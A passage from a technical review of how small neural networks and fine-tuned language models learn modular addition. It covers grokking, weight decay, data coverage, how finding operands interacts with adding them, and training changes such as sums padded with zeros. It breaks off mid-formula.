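A larger modulus requires a smaller share of the pairs, but more pairs in total. Modulo 401, the same kind of network generalized immediately with 20% of the pairs and never with 5% or 10%. The smallest sufficient set is therefore between 16,080 and 32,160 pairs, compared with 2,554 to 3,831 modulo 113. The modulus is three and a half times as large, and the network needs four to thirteen times as many pairs. Modulo 53, the network failed with 30% of the pairs until Nanda and colleagues raised the weight decay from 1 to 5.

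Which pairs the training set contains also matters. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) divided the pairs modulo 97 into two halves but always kept mirrored pairs, such as 5 + 3 and 3 + 5, in the same half. A transformer that generalized after an ordinary random split did not generalize in any of ten runs with this split. Delayed generalization gradually returned as the researchers reduced the share of mirrored pairs they kept together towards 70%.

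Tian and colleagues argue that the special split carries less information because a mirrored sum adds little for a network that ignores the order of the operands. If 5 + 3 and 3 + 5 count as one sum, a random half of the pairs covers 75% of the sums, while the special split covers only 50%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because transformers in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* generalized from a random 20% of the pairs, which covers only 36% of the sums.

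Random splits also make the test easier. When half of the pairs are in the training set, about half of the held-out pairs appear there with their operands swapped. A network that memorized its training examples and learned only that order doesn't matter would score about 50% on the held-out pairs.

### Why does generalization come late?

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that stores the training answers and one that computes them. Both can fit the training data and then lower the loss further by giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training therefore comes to favour the more efficient circuit, which produces higher scores from the same total size of weights.

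The memorizing circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn, but it needs larger weights as the number of examples grows. The general circuit needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. At a critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient. With much less data than that, training favours memorization no matter how long it runs.

From this account, Varma and colleagues predicted two effects that they then found in experiments. A network that had already generalized went back to memorizing when they continued training it on far fewer examples than the critical number. A network trained on close to the critical number improved after a delay but reached only 83% held-out accuracy. The first result suggests that long fine-tuning on a small set of sums, with weight decay, could damage a model's existing ability to add.

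The account also predicts that the critical size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. Nanda and colleagues' result modulo 53 seems to contradict this, since the same share of the pairs was enough at one strength but not at another. The weaker weight decay might have worked with longer training, because weaker decay slows the change from one circuit to the other.

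*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. Training loss plotted against the norm is L-shaped, falling and then staying low at all larger norms, while held-out loss is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data without generalizing, and weight decay slowly moves its norm toward the middle range. Liu and colleagues also use the mismatch between the two curves to explain why the delay depends on the amount of data. In this account, weight decay can also be too strong and push the norm below the useful range.

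A third account concerns features, the internal quantities from which the last layer computes an answer. Early in training, the features barely change, and the network fits its examples by changing how it combines those features. Later, the features adapt to the task. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that a network with two layers and squared activations can fit all its training examples with fixed features, but can't generalize unless it sees nearly all the pairs. It therefore needs far less data once its features start to adapt. In experiments modulo 47, smaller starting weights shortened the delay between fitting the training pairs and generalizing, and small enough weights removed it, although accuracy then improved more slowly on both the training and the held-out pairs.

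### The right structure can come before the right answers

Two studies from 2026 suggest that useful features develop well before accuracy rises. *Two Speeds of Learning* tracks the last layer of a network separately from the rest during training. The features improved slowly from the beginning, while the last layer adapted more quickly and became biased towards the training examples. This makes a sudden switch from fixed to learned features unlikely, but it is consistent with slow feature learning causing the delay.

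Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, recovered a nearly correct method from networks that almost never answered correctly. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and trained on 30% of the input pairs modulo 97. In the hardest condition, Swaroop replaced 30% of the training answers with wrong ones, and the networks scored 0.40% on held-out pairs, below the 1.0% expected from guessing.

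Swaroop measured the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights and the phase, or shift, of each wave. Swaroop then rebuilt the networks with the same frequencies and phases, using perfect square waves for the weights going into each neuron and perfect cosines for the weights coming out. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% of the held-out sums right, averaged over 15 runs.

The same procedure worked on networks trained on correct answers that had just fitted 99% of their training examples. It raised their held-out accuracy from 0% to about 85%. When Swaroop applied it to random weights, accuracy stayed at 1 in 97, so the waves alone do not produce the answers.

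However, the procedure itself supplies part of the solution by removing irregularities, giving every neuron the same strength and setting the biases to zero. When Swaroop kept the strengths and biases that the networks had learned, the newly fitted networks yielded only 37% to 63%. The rebuilding also failed for networks that used a different activation function, tanh. None of these networks had attention layers, so it is unclear how much of a general solution one could recover from a transformer at the same stage.

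A held-out score at chance is weak evidence that a network has learned nothing useful. The network may be partway to a general solution, and stopping training early would keep that progress from showing in the score.

### Same data, different outcomes

Whether a network generalizes can also depend on the operation and the training settings. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer on half of all pairs modulo 97, using the same settings for six operations. The table gives the number of steps to reach 90% held-out accuracy, averaged over three runs.

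| Operation modulo 97 | Steps |
|---|---|
| a + b | about 2,900 |
| a − b | about 3,400 |
| a × b | about 2,600 |
| a² + b² | about 1,900 |
| a² + ab + b² | Never |
| a³ + ab | Never |

The last two operations never exceeded 78%, even in runs of up to 200,000 steps. Half of the pairs may be too few for these operations, or they may need other settings. *Grokking* found that symmetric operations, including a² + ab + b², tended to need less data than similar operations in which the order of the operands matters. But in the same study, the model did not generalize on a³ + ab² + b within the training budget, even with 95% of the pairs.

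Xu also trained networks with a much lower learning rate, less weight decay and a third layer. They took about 570,000 steps to generalize, compared with about 3,000 in the faster setting. The difference almost disappears if one adds up the effect of weight decay. AdamW, the training method Xu used, shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay:

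- In the fast setting, the fraction is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, which adds up to 2.9 over 2,900 steps.
- In the slow setting, it is 0.00005 × 0.1 = 0.000005, which adds up to 2.85 over 570,000 steps.

The networks therefore generalized after almost the same total amount of weight shrinking in both settings. This fits accounts that give weight decay a central role, but it is only one comparison, and the networks also differed in depth.

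More layers do not reliably help. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa trained networks without attention on 20% of the pairs modulo 97. Four of the five two-layer networks generalized, one of them only after 212,000 steps. None of the five four-layer networks generalized. Three of the five eight-layer networks generalized, but these had residual connections, which carry each layer's input past it unchanged.

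The four-layer networks failed because of their hyperparameters. With a wider network, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, all five generalized. The original weight decay had apparently been too strong for them to fit the training examples, so they never reached the usual delay between fitting and generalizing. One-layer transformers generalized in all five runs, between 30,000 and 76,000 steps after fitting their training data.

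### A tiny pretrained model over many runs

The closest experiment to fine-tuning a language model on modular arithmetic used a model with only 11,856 weights. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) fine-tuned Glimmer-1-Base, which has the same basic design as Llama but has only two layers and represents each token as a vector of 16 numbers. Its developers had trained it on 500,000 tokens of educational web text. The model writes incoherently and does no better than chance on standard tests.

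Ootani wrote the problems as text, such as "7+5=" for a sum modulo 10, and used moduli up to 10 so that each answer is one digit. Most experiments had at least ten runs with different random seeds, which determine choices such as which problems to hold out. A run counted as a success if its held-out accuracy reached 70% at any point. Training lasted up to 1,200 or 1,500 passes.

For expressions with four operands, success depended sharply on the share of possible inputs included in the training data. Each operand was a digit from 0 to 9, so there were always 10,000 possible inputs.

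| Task | 5% coverage | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab + cd) mod 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (ab + cd) mod 9 | Not tested | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (ab + cd) mod 10 | Not tested | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)(c + d) mod 10 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In a separate set of ten runs, a small model failed to learn (ab + cd) mod 10 every time at about 8% coverage. The same model learned it almost perfectly at 40% coverage, so the failures at 8% don't show that the task is too hard for a model of that size.

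The modulus mattered more than the form of the expression. With 2,000 examples, all ten runs succeeded modulo 8 for both forms, but modulo 10, only four runs succeeded for ab + cd and three for (a + b)(c + d). With 3,000 examples, at least nine runs succeeded for every combination of form and modulus.

In Ootani's experiments the required coverage rises with the modulus, while in Nanda and colleagues' it falls. The results are compatible because the inputs differed. Nanda and colleagues used residues as operands, so a larger modulus also gave them many more possible pairs. Ootani always used the ten digits, so a larger modulus meant more possible answers but no more inputs. The rise in Ootani's experiments had exceptions. For (ab + c) at 30% coverage, all ten runs failed modulo 5 and all ten succeeded modulo 6. Ootani attributes this to 5 dividing the range of ten digits evenly.

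Weight decay had a strong effect on (a + b) mod 10. With 80 of the 100 pairs in training, 20% of runs succeeded without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. At 0.1, there was almost none of the long delay seen in other studies between learning the training pairs and generalizing to held-out ones. Held-out accuracy jumped between passes 320 and 760, when training accuracy was only slightly ahead.

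The outcome of a single run could depend on rounding errors. Ootani trained 300 pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same seed, data, example order and starting weights, and differed only in whether the computer used one processor thread or four. The number of threads changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. In 49 pairs, one model succeeded and the other failed. Held-out accuracy fell from 80% to 0% in one pair and rose from 25% to 100% in another. The overall success rate hardly changed, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. Switching from a CPU to a GPU had a similar effect, reversing 19 of 100 outcomes while the total successes were 86 and 85.

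One failed run is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can learn a task. If the true success rate is 27%, three runs will all fail 39% of the time. Ootani initially saw what looked like large effects of thread count and graphics processors in the study's own data, but both disappeared over many paired runs.

### Splitting the problem between two models

Ootani also compared ways of spending 160 training examples on (ab + cd) mod 10. One model trained on 160 complete problems and answered directly. In the alternative, a multiplication model and an addition model trained on 80 examples each. The first computed ab and cd, and the second added the results. A further model trained on the 160 complete problems but wrote out both products before the sum, a format known as a scratchpad. These are the results for a weight decay of 0.1:

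| Method | Successful runs | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, direct answer | 0 of 10 | 21% |
| One model with a scratchpad | 0 of 10 | 31% |
| Two specialists | 10 of 10 | 89% |

The 160 complete problems cover 1.6% of the 10,000 possible inputs, while 80 examples cover 80% of the 100 possible products or sums. Ootani concludes that the specialists succeeded because of this higher coverage, and that written steps do not help without it.

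The scratchpad result doesn't fully support this conclusion. By the coverage formula, 160 random problems contain about 80% of the possible pairs for ab and about 80% for cd. The scratchpad model was therefore trained on as large a share of the products as the multiplication specialist, but it wrote both products correctly on only 31% of held-out problems. This is probably because it also had to learn which two of the four digits to use at each step, whereas the specialists received only the digits they needed. A single tiny network may also have had trouble learning both operations.

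The specialists did not always learn a general method either. In one run, the addition model got 97% of the sums right for pairs in its training data and 10% for the others. In another, it did equally well on both. If all the specialists had only memorized their examples, they would get both products and the final sum right in about half of the problems (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). Their mean accuracy of 89% suggests that many of them generalized to some extent.

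The experiment covered only one very small model, Glimmer, and moduli up to 10. Glimmer had also learned too little arithmetic in pretraining to help with the task. In that respect, it is closer to a network trained from scratch than to a pretrained model such as Llama-3.1-8B.

### Do the results apply to large pretrained models?

Ordinary fine-tuning differs greatly from the training runs in which small networks learn modular addition.

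| Experiment | Training pairs | Coverage | Passes until generalization | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, modulo 97 | about 4,700 | 50% | about 320 | 1 |
| Nanda and colleagues, modulo 113 | about 3,830 | 30% | about 10,000 | 1 |
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, transformers modulo 97 | 1,882 | 20% | 32,000 to 80,000 | 1 |
| Ootani, modulo 10 | 80 | 80% | 320 to 760 | 0.1 |

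By comparison, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for less than one pass through their data, and Dave and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only 1,500 addition problems. Hugging Face's Trainer, a widely used fine-tuning program, has long defaulted to three passes and no weight decay.

Even with weight decay, a short run hardly shrinks the weights. Multiplying a learning rate of 0.0001 by a weight decay of 0.01 and by 1,000 steps gives 0.001, about 3,000 times less than in Xu's experiments. With LoRA, weight decay shrinks only the added matrices, so it pulls the model back towards its pretrained state. *Grokking* tests a similar method that pulls a network towards its starting weights instead of zero. This improved generalization, but less than ordinary weight decay did.

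A large model is therefore unlikely to go through a long delay and then generalize during an ordinary fine-tuning run. It may not need to, because enough data can remove the delay. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* on a different task, in which models had to combine two facts, such as who someone's wife is and when she was born. A model took about a million steps to learn to combine the facts when some of them had few combined examples, but about 300,000 steps when those facts had many more. It used the same internal route to the answer in both cases.

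The model's learning transferred only partly to new facts. After fine-tuning on 2,000 of them, it could use a new fact in the first step but not in the second. The experiments covered only transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer, so standard language models may behave differently.

Features from earlier training can also replace data. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. One experiment took the encoder, the part that reads the number, from a model that had already learned the task, and trained only a new part to write the answer. With 1,000 training numbers, accuracy reached 96%, compared with 27% when the encoder had random weights. General pretraining would provide a much worse starting point for an unfamiliar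 modulus, because this encoder had learned exactly the task being tested.

The amount of data the models needed also depended on the base. They reached 90% accuracy with about 400 different numbers in base 6 but needed about 7,300 in base 2. In base 6, multiplying by 3 never passes a carry further than the next digit, so each digit of the answer depends on fewer digits of the input. This suggests measuring coverage by the cases a model still has to learn, which depend on the notation and on what the model can already do.

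If a pretrained model computes the ordinary total first, the cases it has to learn are totals rather than pairs, and addition modulo 113 has only 225 possible totals. A set of 1,000 random examples contains 7.5% of the pairs, but about 97% of new random sums have a total that appears in the set. Such a model could therefore need far less data than a network trained from scratch, provided that fine-tuning builds on the addition it already knows.

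## What changes when the addition is one step of a larger problem?

When modular addition is one step of a larger problem, the model first has to find or derive the numbers to add. These may be the values of variables, the results of earlier steps or digits somewhere in a text. A model that can add modulo 23 still gets the problem wrong if it adds the wrong numbers. In most experiments that separate getting the operands from adding them, transformers learned the modular addition but had trouble getting the right operands.

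### Errors multiply

If a model gets each step right with probability r and its errors are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability rⁿ, as with the carries in a long addition. At 90% per step, it solves 59% of five-step problems.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

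Each step can fail because the model finds the wrong operands or because it adds them incorrectly. A model that finds the right operands 95% of the time and adds them correctly 95% of the time gets about 90% of its steps right.

Later steps seldom correct an error. If only one operand is wrong, the modular sum is wrong too. If both are wrong, the errors cancel about one time in 22 when working modulo 23. The main exception is multiplication by zero, which gives 0 even if the other factor is wrong.

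Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove that when a network writes down intermediate results and uses them in later steps, the error rate on the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates on the individual steps, each measured with correct earlier results. The bound doesn't require the errors to be independent. For example, if each of five steps has an error rate of 10%, at least 50% of the final answers are correct.

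The accuracy of each step can't be calculated from the final score alone. A score of 59% on five-step problems could come from a model that is 90% accurate at every step, or from one that adds perfectly but always fails on one kind of problem.

### How the search and the addition can block each other

Wrong operands also weaken the training signal. A model that finds all but one of the operands and uses an unrelated number for the missing one does no better than guessing, as the independence proof shows.

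Suppose a model can neither find the operands nor add them, and its training data contains only final answers. Each skill then gets a useful training signal only once the model has learned the other. Finding the right operands hardly lowers the loss, because the model still adds them incorrectly. Learning to add hardly helps either while most of the numbers it adds are the wrong ones.

A toy model shows how weakness in one step slows learning of the other. Let s measure how well the search works and t how well the addition works, and let the loss be ½(1 − st)². The gradient for s is −t(1 − st). If both start at 0.01, each initially improves at about a hundredth of the speed it would if the other were 1. The loss stays flat for a long time, then falls quickly once both have grown. If t is 1 from the start, there is no plateau.

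*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tests a three-part version of this idea on a real circuit. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what came after it. A transformer can use one to look up the value of b after reading "b = 17". The transformer in the experiment stayed at about 50% accuracy for a while, choosing randomly between two labels in its input, and then suddenly became almost perfect.

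The researchers repeated the training with some parts of the circuit fixed in their finished form. With the first layer's part fixed, the sudden improvement came after about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. With everything fixed except the copying, the loss fell smoothly from the start. The transformer also learned the whole circuit with no parts fixed, so here the parts delayed each other's learning but did not prevent it.

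An experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues comes closer to modular addition. Each problem consisted of several small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The network had to work out whether the number of downward lines was odd or even, which is a sum modulo 2 whose operands it had to read from the images.

When the labels gave only the final answer, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. Adding the slope of each line to the labels let it learn the task within 2,500 steps for every number of images tested. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the failure to gradients with too much noise relative to the signal, rather than to a plateau like the one in the toy model. Either mechanism would make it hard to learn both parts from final answers alone.

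The success with two images shows that a network can sometimes learn to find two operands and combine them at the same time. This matters for reasoning tests, where most additions have two operands. The blocking can also be one-sided. In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, the search held up the addition, but there was no sign that the addition held up the search.

Skills can also slow each other down by competing. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a transformer that sorted three- and four-digit numbers learned to compare first digits much earlier when it did not also have to learn to compare lengths.

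### Assign and Add: sums first, variables second

Exoo and colleagues followed both skills through training. Their transformer had two layers, and its problems drew their variables from a set of 12, as in "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?" modulo 59. The trained model solves this problem as follows:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it, so the vector for 17 also carries the name b. The final equals sign attends to the two operands, b and 19, and picks up the name b.
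2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number that carries the same name, 17, and to the plain operand, 19.
3. The feed-forward network adds 17 and 19, using waves like those in networks trained only on modular addition.

The model learned to add plain numbers within the first 5,000 training steps, while the lookup was only beginning to form. Until then, the equals sign attended only to operands that were plain numbers. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, it also began to attend to variables, and accuracy on problems with variables jumped.

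A second jump came between steps 14,500 and 16,000. Until then, the model had failed on every problem with b as the second operand, because b never appeared in that position during training and the equals sign did not attend to it properly. A run with different starting weights had the same two jumps at other times, and a different variable caused the failures that lasted until the second jump.

The model used the same addition circuit for plain sums and sums with variables. Just before the feed-forward network, the vectors for "3 + 4" and for "b + c" with b = 3 and c = 4 were almost identical. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this circuit from the rest of the model and gave it every pair of numbers directly, it got 99.94% of the sums right.

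Because of this sharing, what the model has learned about plain sums also helps it solve sums with variables. It solved 99.4% of problems with number pairs that never appeared in training in any form, and 99.6% of problems with a variable in a new position.

### Why working addition helps the search

Exoo and colleagues also analyzed a simplified version of the model mathematically. Suppose the addition circuit already works and receives the number 19. Adding a little of the vector for another number m then raises only the score of 19 + m. In the example above, more attention to 17 raises the score of the correct answer, 36, while more attention to 42 raises the score of 2. Gradient updates therefore increase attention to 17.

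They prove that, under these conditions, a single training step on one-variable problems mainly strengthens name matching in the second layer. If the addition circuit were untrained, more attention to 17 would change the scores unpredictably, so the gradient would not reliably increase that attention.

The proof supports the claim that working addition gives the search a clear signal, which is half of the blocking argument. It does not show that the search must fail without working addition. It also assumes that the first layer already copies variable names correctly.

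### Training data without plain sums

Exoo and colleagues measured how much data the model needed to generalize within 30,000 steps. For plain sums, it had to train on about 25% of the 3,481 ordered pairs, or roughly 870. For sums of two variables, it needed about one two-variable problem in the training data for every five plain sums.

The second figure suggests that examples of the complete task can be fairly rare if the data also teaches the addition separately. But plain sums were always at least as common as sums of two variables, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the data has no plain sums, as in a fine-tuning set where every operand is a variable or an earlier result. By the blocking argument, a model should learn more slowly from such a set, or not at all.

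Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, tested the effect of missing easy examples on a related task. A model starts with an item from a fixed list and applies a series of reorderings. Half of these are in the input, and the model has to learn the other half in training. (Adding a fixed residue is one such reordering, because it moves every number the same distance round the circle.)

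They proved that when all the training problems have the full length, a broad class of learning methods, often used as a model of gradient descent, needs exponentially more examples or computing steps as the series gets longer. If the training data includes shorter problems, this requirement grows only polynomially. In an idealized version of their model, the later layers get a gradient of exactly zero until the earlier ones have learned their part, because an untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly and passes on no useful information.

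They also trained a standard transformer on problems with four rounds. It learned the task from 100,000 examples with one, two or four rounds, but not from examples that all had four rounds. This is good evidence that a model can fail on a composite task because it wasn't trained on easier examples, though the experiment did not include modular addition.

Some models do learn search and addition together. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, trained small transformers to find marked numbers in a sequence of 32 tokens and add them modulo 8 or 16. A typical run reached 100% accuracy. Each problem had between one and six marked numbers. Problems with only one need no addition, so they can train the search on its own.

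The blocking should be weaker in a pretrained language model, which can usually look up variables and add small numbers before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning mainly has to teach it to reduce the sum to its remainder. But no study in this report compares fine-tuning sets with and without plain sums.

### Premises in order and out of order

Lin and colleagues studied longer chains, in which most operands are results of earlier steps. Given "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b", for example, the model has to give c directly. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on problems with one to five steps. The data included every possible one-step sum and difference modulo 23, so the model could learn the arithmetic separately, and 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps.

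When the equations came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every test problem of up to five steps, 99% of those with six, and almost 90% of those with seven. Patching showed that the model computed each result at the end of its equation and passed that result to the next equation. When Lin and colleagues stopped the model from attending to anything before the current equation, it could no longer solve the problems, but it recovered quickly once it could attend to the previous result.

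When the equations are in order, the variable in an equation always stands for the result just before it, so the model doesn't need to search for it by name. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on shuffled equations, its accuracy on new shuffled problems fell from 100% for two steps to 53% for four and 37% for five. Putting the test equations in order raised five-step accuracy only to 43%, so the shuffled training had taught the model a different method.

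Lin and colleagues traced the failure to a shortcut. In the example above, c equals 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, so a model can collect the numbers with the signs in front of them, in any order, and ignore the variables. The shortcut fails if a variable is subtracted. If b = 3 − a, then c = 4 + 3 − 6 − 2, which is 22 modulo 23, and the 6 and 2 from a have changed sign. A second subtraction of this kind changes them back. To get the signs right, the model has to determine whether the number of such subtractions is odd or even, which is a parity problem.

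The following table gives accuracy on shuffled problems with five steps, by the number of subtracted variables. Chance is 4.3%.

| Model and training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, from scratch | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained, 20 times as many five-step templates | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
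| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

When no variables are subtracted, each of these problems amounts to adding and subtracting six numbers modulo 23. Even the weakest model got 90% of them right when answering directly, so it had learned the modular arithmetic, and its errors came from how the equations fitted together.

This breakdown also shows that the 37% overall score is misleading. In Lin and colleagues' data, a variable is subtracted in a quarter of the steps after the first, so about 32% of five-step problems have no subtracted variable. Most of the overall score comes from these problems. Applying the formula for independent errors to that score gives an accuracy of 82% at every step, but the model was nearly perfect on problems with no subtracted variable and close to guessing on most of the rest.

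The last row of the table is especially relevant to fine-tuning because Qwen2.5-1.5B is an ordinary pretrained language model, with 1.5 billion weights. Fine-tuning taught it to add modulo 23 inside longer problems, and it solved well over half of the hardest ones. A lack of data explains at least part of the failure, since more templates raised GPT-2 Medium's score on the hardest problems from 8% to 44% in Lin and colleagues' own results. They nevertheless conclude that more data does not fix the underlying flaw.

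Commercial models from 2024 that answered directly had the same weakness. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from almost 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. Every result in these problems was between 0 and 22, so the modulus can't have caused the drop.

Tracing variables is a substantial task even without arithmetic. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a transformer on 17-line programs that only set variables to constants or to other variables, with irrelevant assignments mixed in. The transformer's test accuracy rose in three separate phases, two of which began with a sudden improvement.

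### When the model must also work out the rule

Some tests state neither the rule nor the operands. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each number is a weighted sum of the previous two, modulo 127, and the weights determine the rule. With weights of 1 and 1, for example, 13 and 21 are followed by 34.

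A two-layer model learned ten rules when a tag before each number named the rule, but only two when it had to infer the rule from earlier numbers. A larger model learned three this way, but no model learned four when all the rules were in the data from the start. Both versions of the task require the same kind of sum, so most of the added difficulty comes from identifying the rule.

Hiding some of the numbers made the task even harder. With two unnamed rules and 10% of the numbers hidden, a four-layer model failed to learn both rules in 1,200 passes. It reached 98% accuracy when it first learned both rules with nothing hidden. This fits the blocking argument, but introducing the rules one at a time also worked, even with numbers hidden from the start.

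Chen and colleagues also found a shortcut that reduces the number of operands. If each number is the sum of the previous three, it also equals twice the previous number minus the number four places back, which takes two operands instead of three. Their models readily learned this version but struggled to predict the fourth number, where the shortcut does not yet apply. Average accuracy can hide this failure because every later number can be predicted from two operands.

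In one experiment, the addition itself seems to have been the obstacle. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) gave transformers up to 32 examples of a rule ax + by modulo 29, without stating a or b. A two-layer model learned to scale an example. If x = 1 and y = 2 gave 5, it could infer that x = 3 and y = 6 give 15. But it had trouble adding examples together, which it needed to do for inputs that weren't multiples of an example. A four-layer model learned to do both. The paper attributes the difference to the smaller model's limited capacity.

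### Moving the sum to another place in the text

A model may fail to find its operands even when the whole problem is a single sum. In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, Yudin (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to compute sums modulo 97, reading them one character at a time. The model trained on half of all pairs of numbers, always in the same simple format, and got 96.8% of new pairs right. When Yudin put filler text before the sum, moving the first digit to any of six later positions, accuracy fell to about 1%, the level of guessing.

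The transformer used a separate learned vector for each position in the text. In the original training data, digits never appeared at the later positions, so the model probably never learned to read them there. It also scored only 1.2% when the question used unfamiliar words.

To fix this, Yudin varied the sum's position during training. The first digit initially appeared between positions 10 and 30, and the range later widened to 70. Each pair appeared in four versions, and the model was penalized for giving them different scores. The full remedy also varied the wording and put special markers around the sum. A variant of this remedy used ALiBi, which replaces the position vectors with a rule that weakens attention as distance increases.

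| Training | Position 0 | Position 8 | Position 16 | Position 32 | Position 64 | Unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 99.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Varied positions | 5.7% | 8.0% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 60.3% |
| Full remedy | 5.0% | 22.3% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 99.3% | 80.5% |
| Full remedy with ALiBi | 32.0% | 30.7% | 33.7% | 39.7% | 36.0% | 15.5% |

The scores for unfamiliar wording are for questions without markers. With markers around the sum, the full remedy reached 94.5%.

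The remedy worked at the positions it covered, but accuracy was low at positions 0 and 8, which the new training left out. The models had therefore learned to read sums at many positions but not all of them. A pretrained language model is less likely to fail so completely, because its training texts contain numbers throughout. Still, if every fine-tuning example uses the same template, the examples can't show whether the model depends on it.

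With ALiBi, accuracy was about the same at every position, but it never exceeded 40%. Yudin suggests that the model needs exact positions to group digits into numbers. The experiment used only one training setup, of 5,000 steps, so longer training or other settings might have produced a model that could add at any position.

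## Which changes to training make models learn it?

Small transformers can learn to add as many as 128 residues if their training data includes easier sums, while ordinary training leaves their accuracy at chance. Other methods for long sums give the model a more informative target or teach it the intermediate results. With two operands, the usual problem is too few pairs or too little training, and using an embedding from another network can make training several times faster.

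The experiments on modular sums mostly used small networks trained from scratch, so they show which changes to training can help, but not how much those changes would help a pretrained language model.

### Easier inputs: sums with many zeros

Saxena and colleagues add zeros to the training sums. For each example, they choose how many of the sum's N places to fill, put random residues in that many places and set the others to zero. The probability of filling n places is proportional to 1/√(N − n + 1), so full sums are the most common. With 16 operands, 15% of examples have every place filled, about 4% have only one filled, and the average is just over ten. The test sums have random residues in every place.

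The model receives each residue as a point on a circle and outputs another point as its answer. Training can get stuck with the model outputting the centre of the circle, which is uninformative. To discourage this, Saxena and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, 0.0001 × (r² + 1/r²), where r is the output's distance from the centre. The penalty is smallest on the circle and becomes very large near the centre.

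For 16 operands modulo 257, these changes raised the share of answers that were off by at most 0.5% of the modulus from 1.3% to 99.8%. With 128 operands, that share was 93% to 96% for four moduli between 257 and 974,269. Each model trained on ten million different examples and saw each one about ten times, which took around three hours on one graphics processor. The zeros and the penalty added almost no training time.

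At 16 operands, the zeros accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The same architecture scored 1.2% without the zeros and 99.9% without the penalty. The penalty made more difference in a harder task from cryptography, in which the model had to learn sums over a hidden subset of the operands. In that task, 10% to 20% of runs revealed the subset with the penalty, and none did without it.

Zeros may help because they reduce the number of wraps, by about a third on average. They may also help by letting a model benefit from using only some of the operands. With 16 operands, any given operand is zero in about 36% of the training examples, so a model that adds only the others can be right at least that often.

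An experiment with other filler numbers supports the second reason. Saxena and colleagues replaced the extra zeros with a fixed number, such as 3,176 for the modulus 3,329. A sum of 64 operands that are almost all 3,176 wraps about 60 times, nearly twice as often as an average ordinary sum. Yet 99.3% of the model's answers were off by at most 1% of the modulus, compared with 99.4% when the filler was zero. The method can therefore work without reducing the number of wraps.

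The models learned sums with few filled places before longer ones, even though the mixture of examples stayed the same throughout training. A curriculum, which starts with easy examples and then switches to the full set, was less reliable. For 128 operands modulo 257, it averaged 85.1% over eight runs and varied widely, while the fixed mixture averaged 95.8%.

The method also works for parity. On sequences of 256 bits, a model trained only on that length scored 50.2%, and one trained on varied lengths scored 99.4%. The method worked less well when the model had to multiply and add, as many reasoning tests require. For a sum of four products modulo 257, 30% of answers were off by no more than 1% of the modulus. For eight products, 2% were, the same as guessing.

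### Easier targets: a larger modulus

Kikuchi and colleagues object that extra zeros make the training data unlike the test data. They prove a lower bound on the harm this can do. If a model's average error is ε on sums without any zeros and δ on data like its training set, its test error exceeds δ-type training error by at least

ε × (1 − 1/q)^N − δ.

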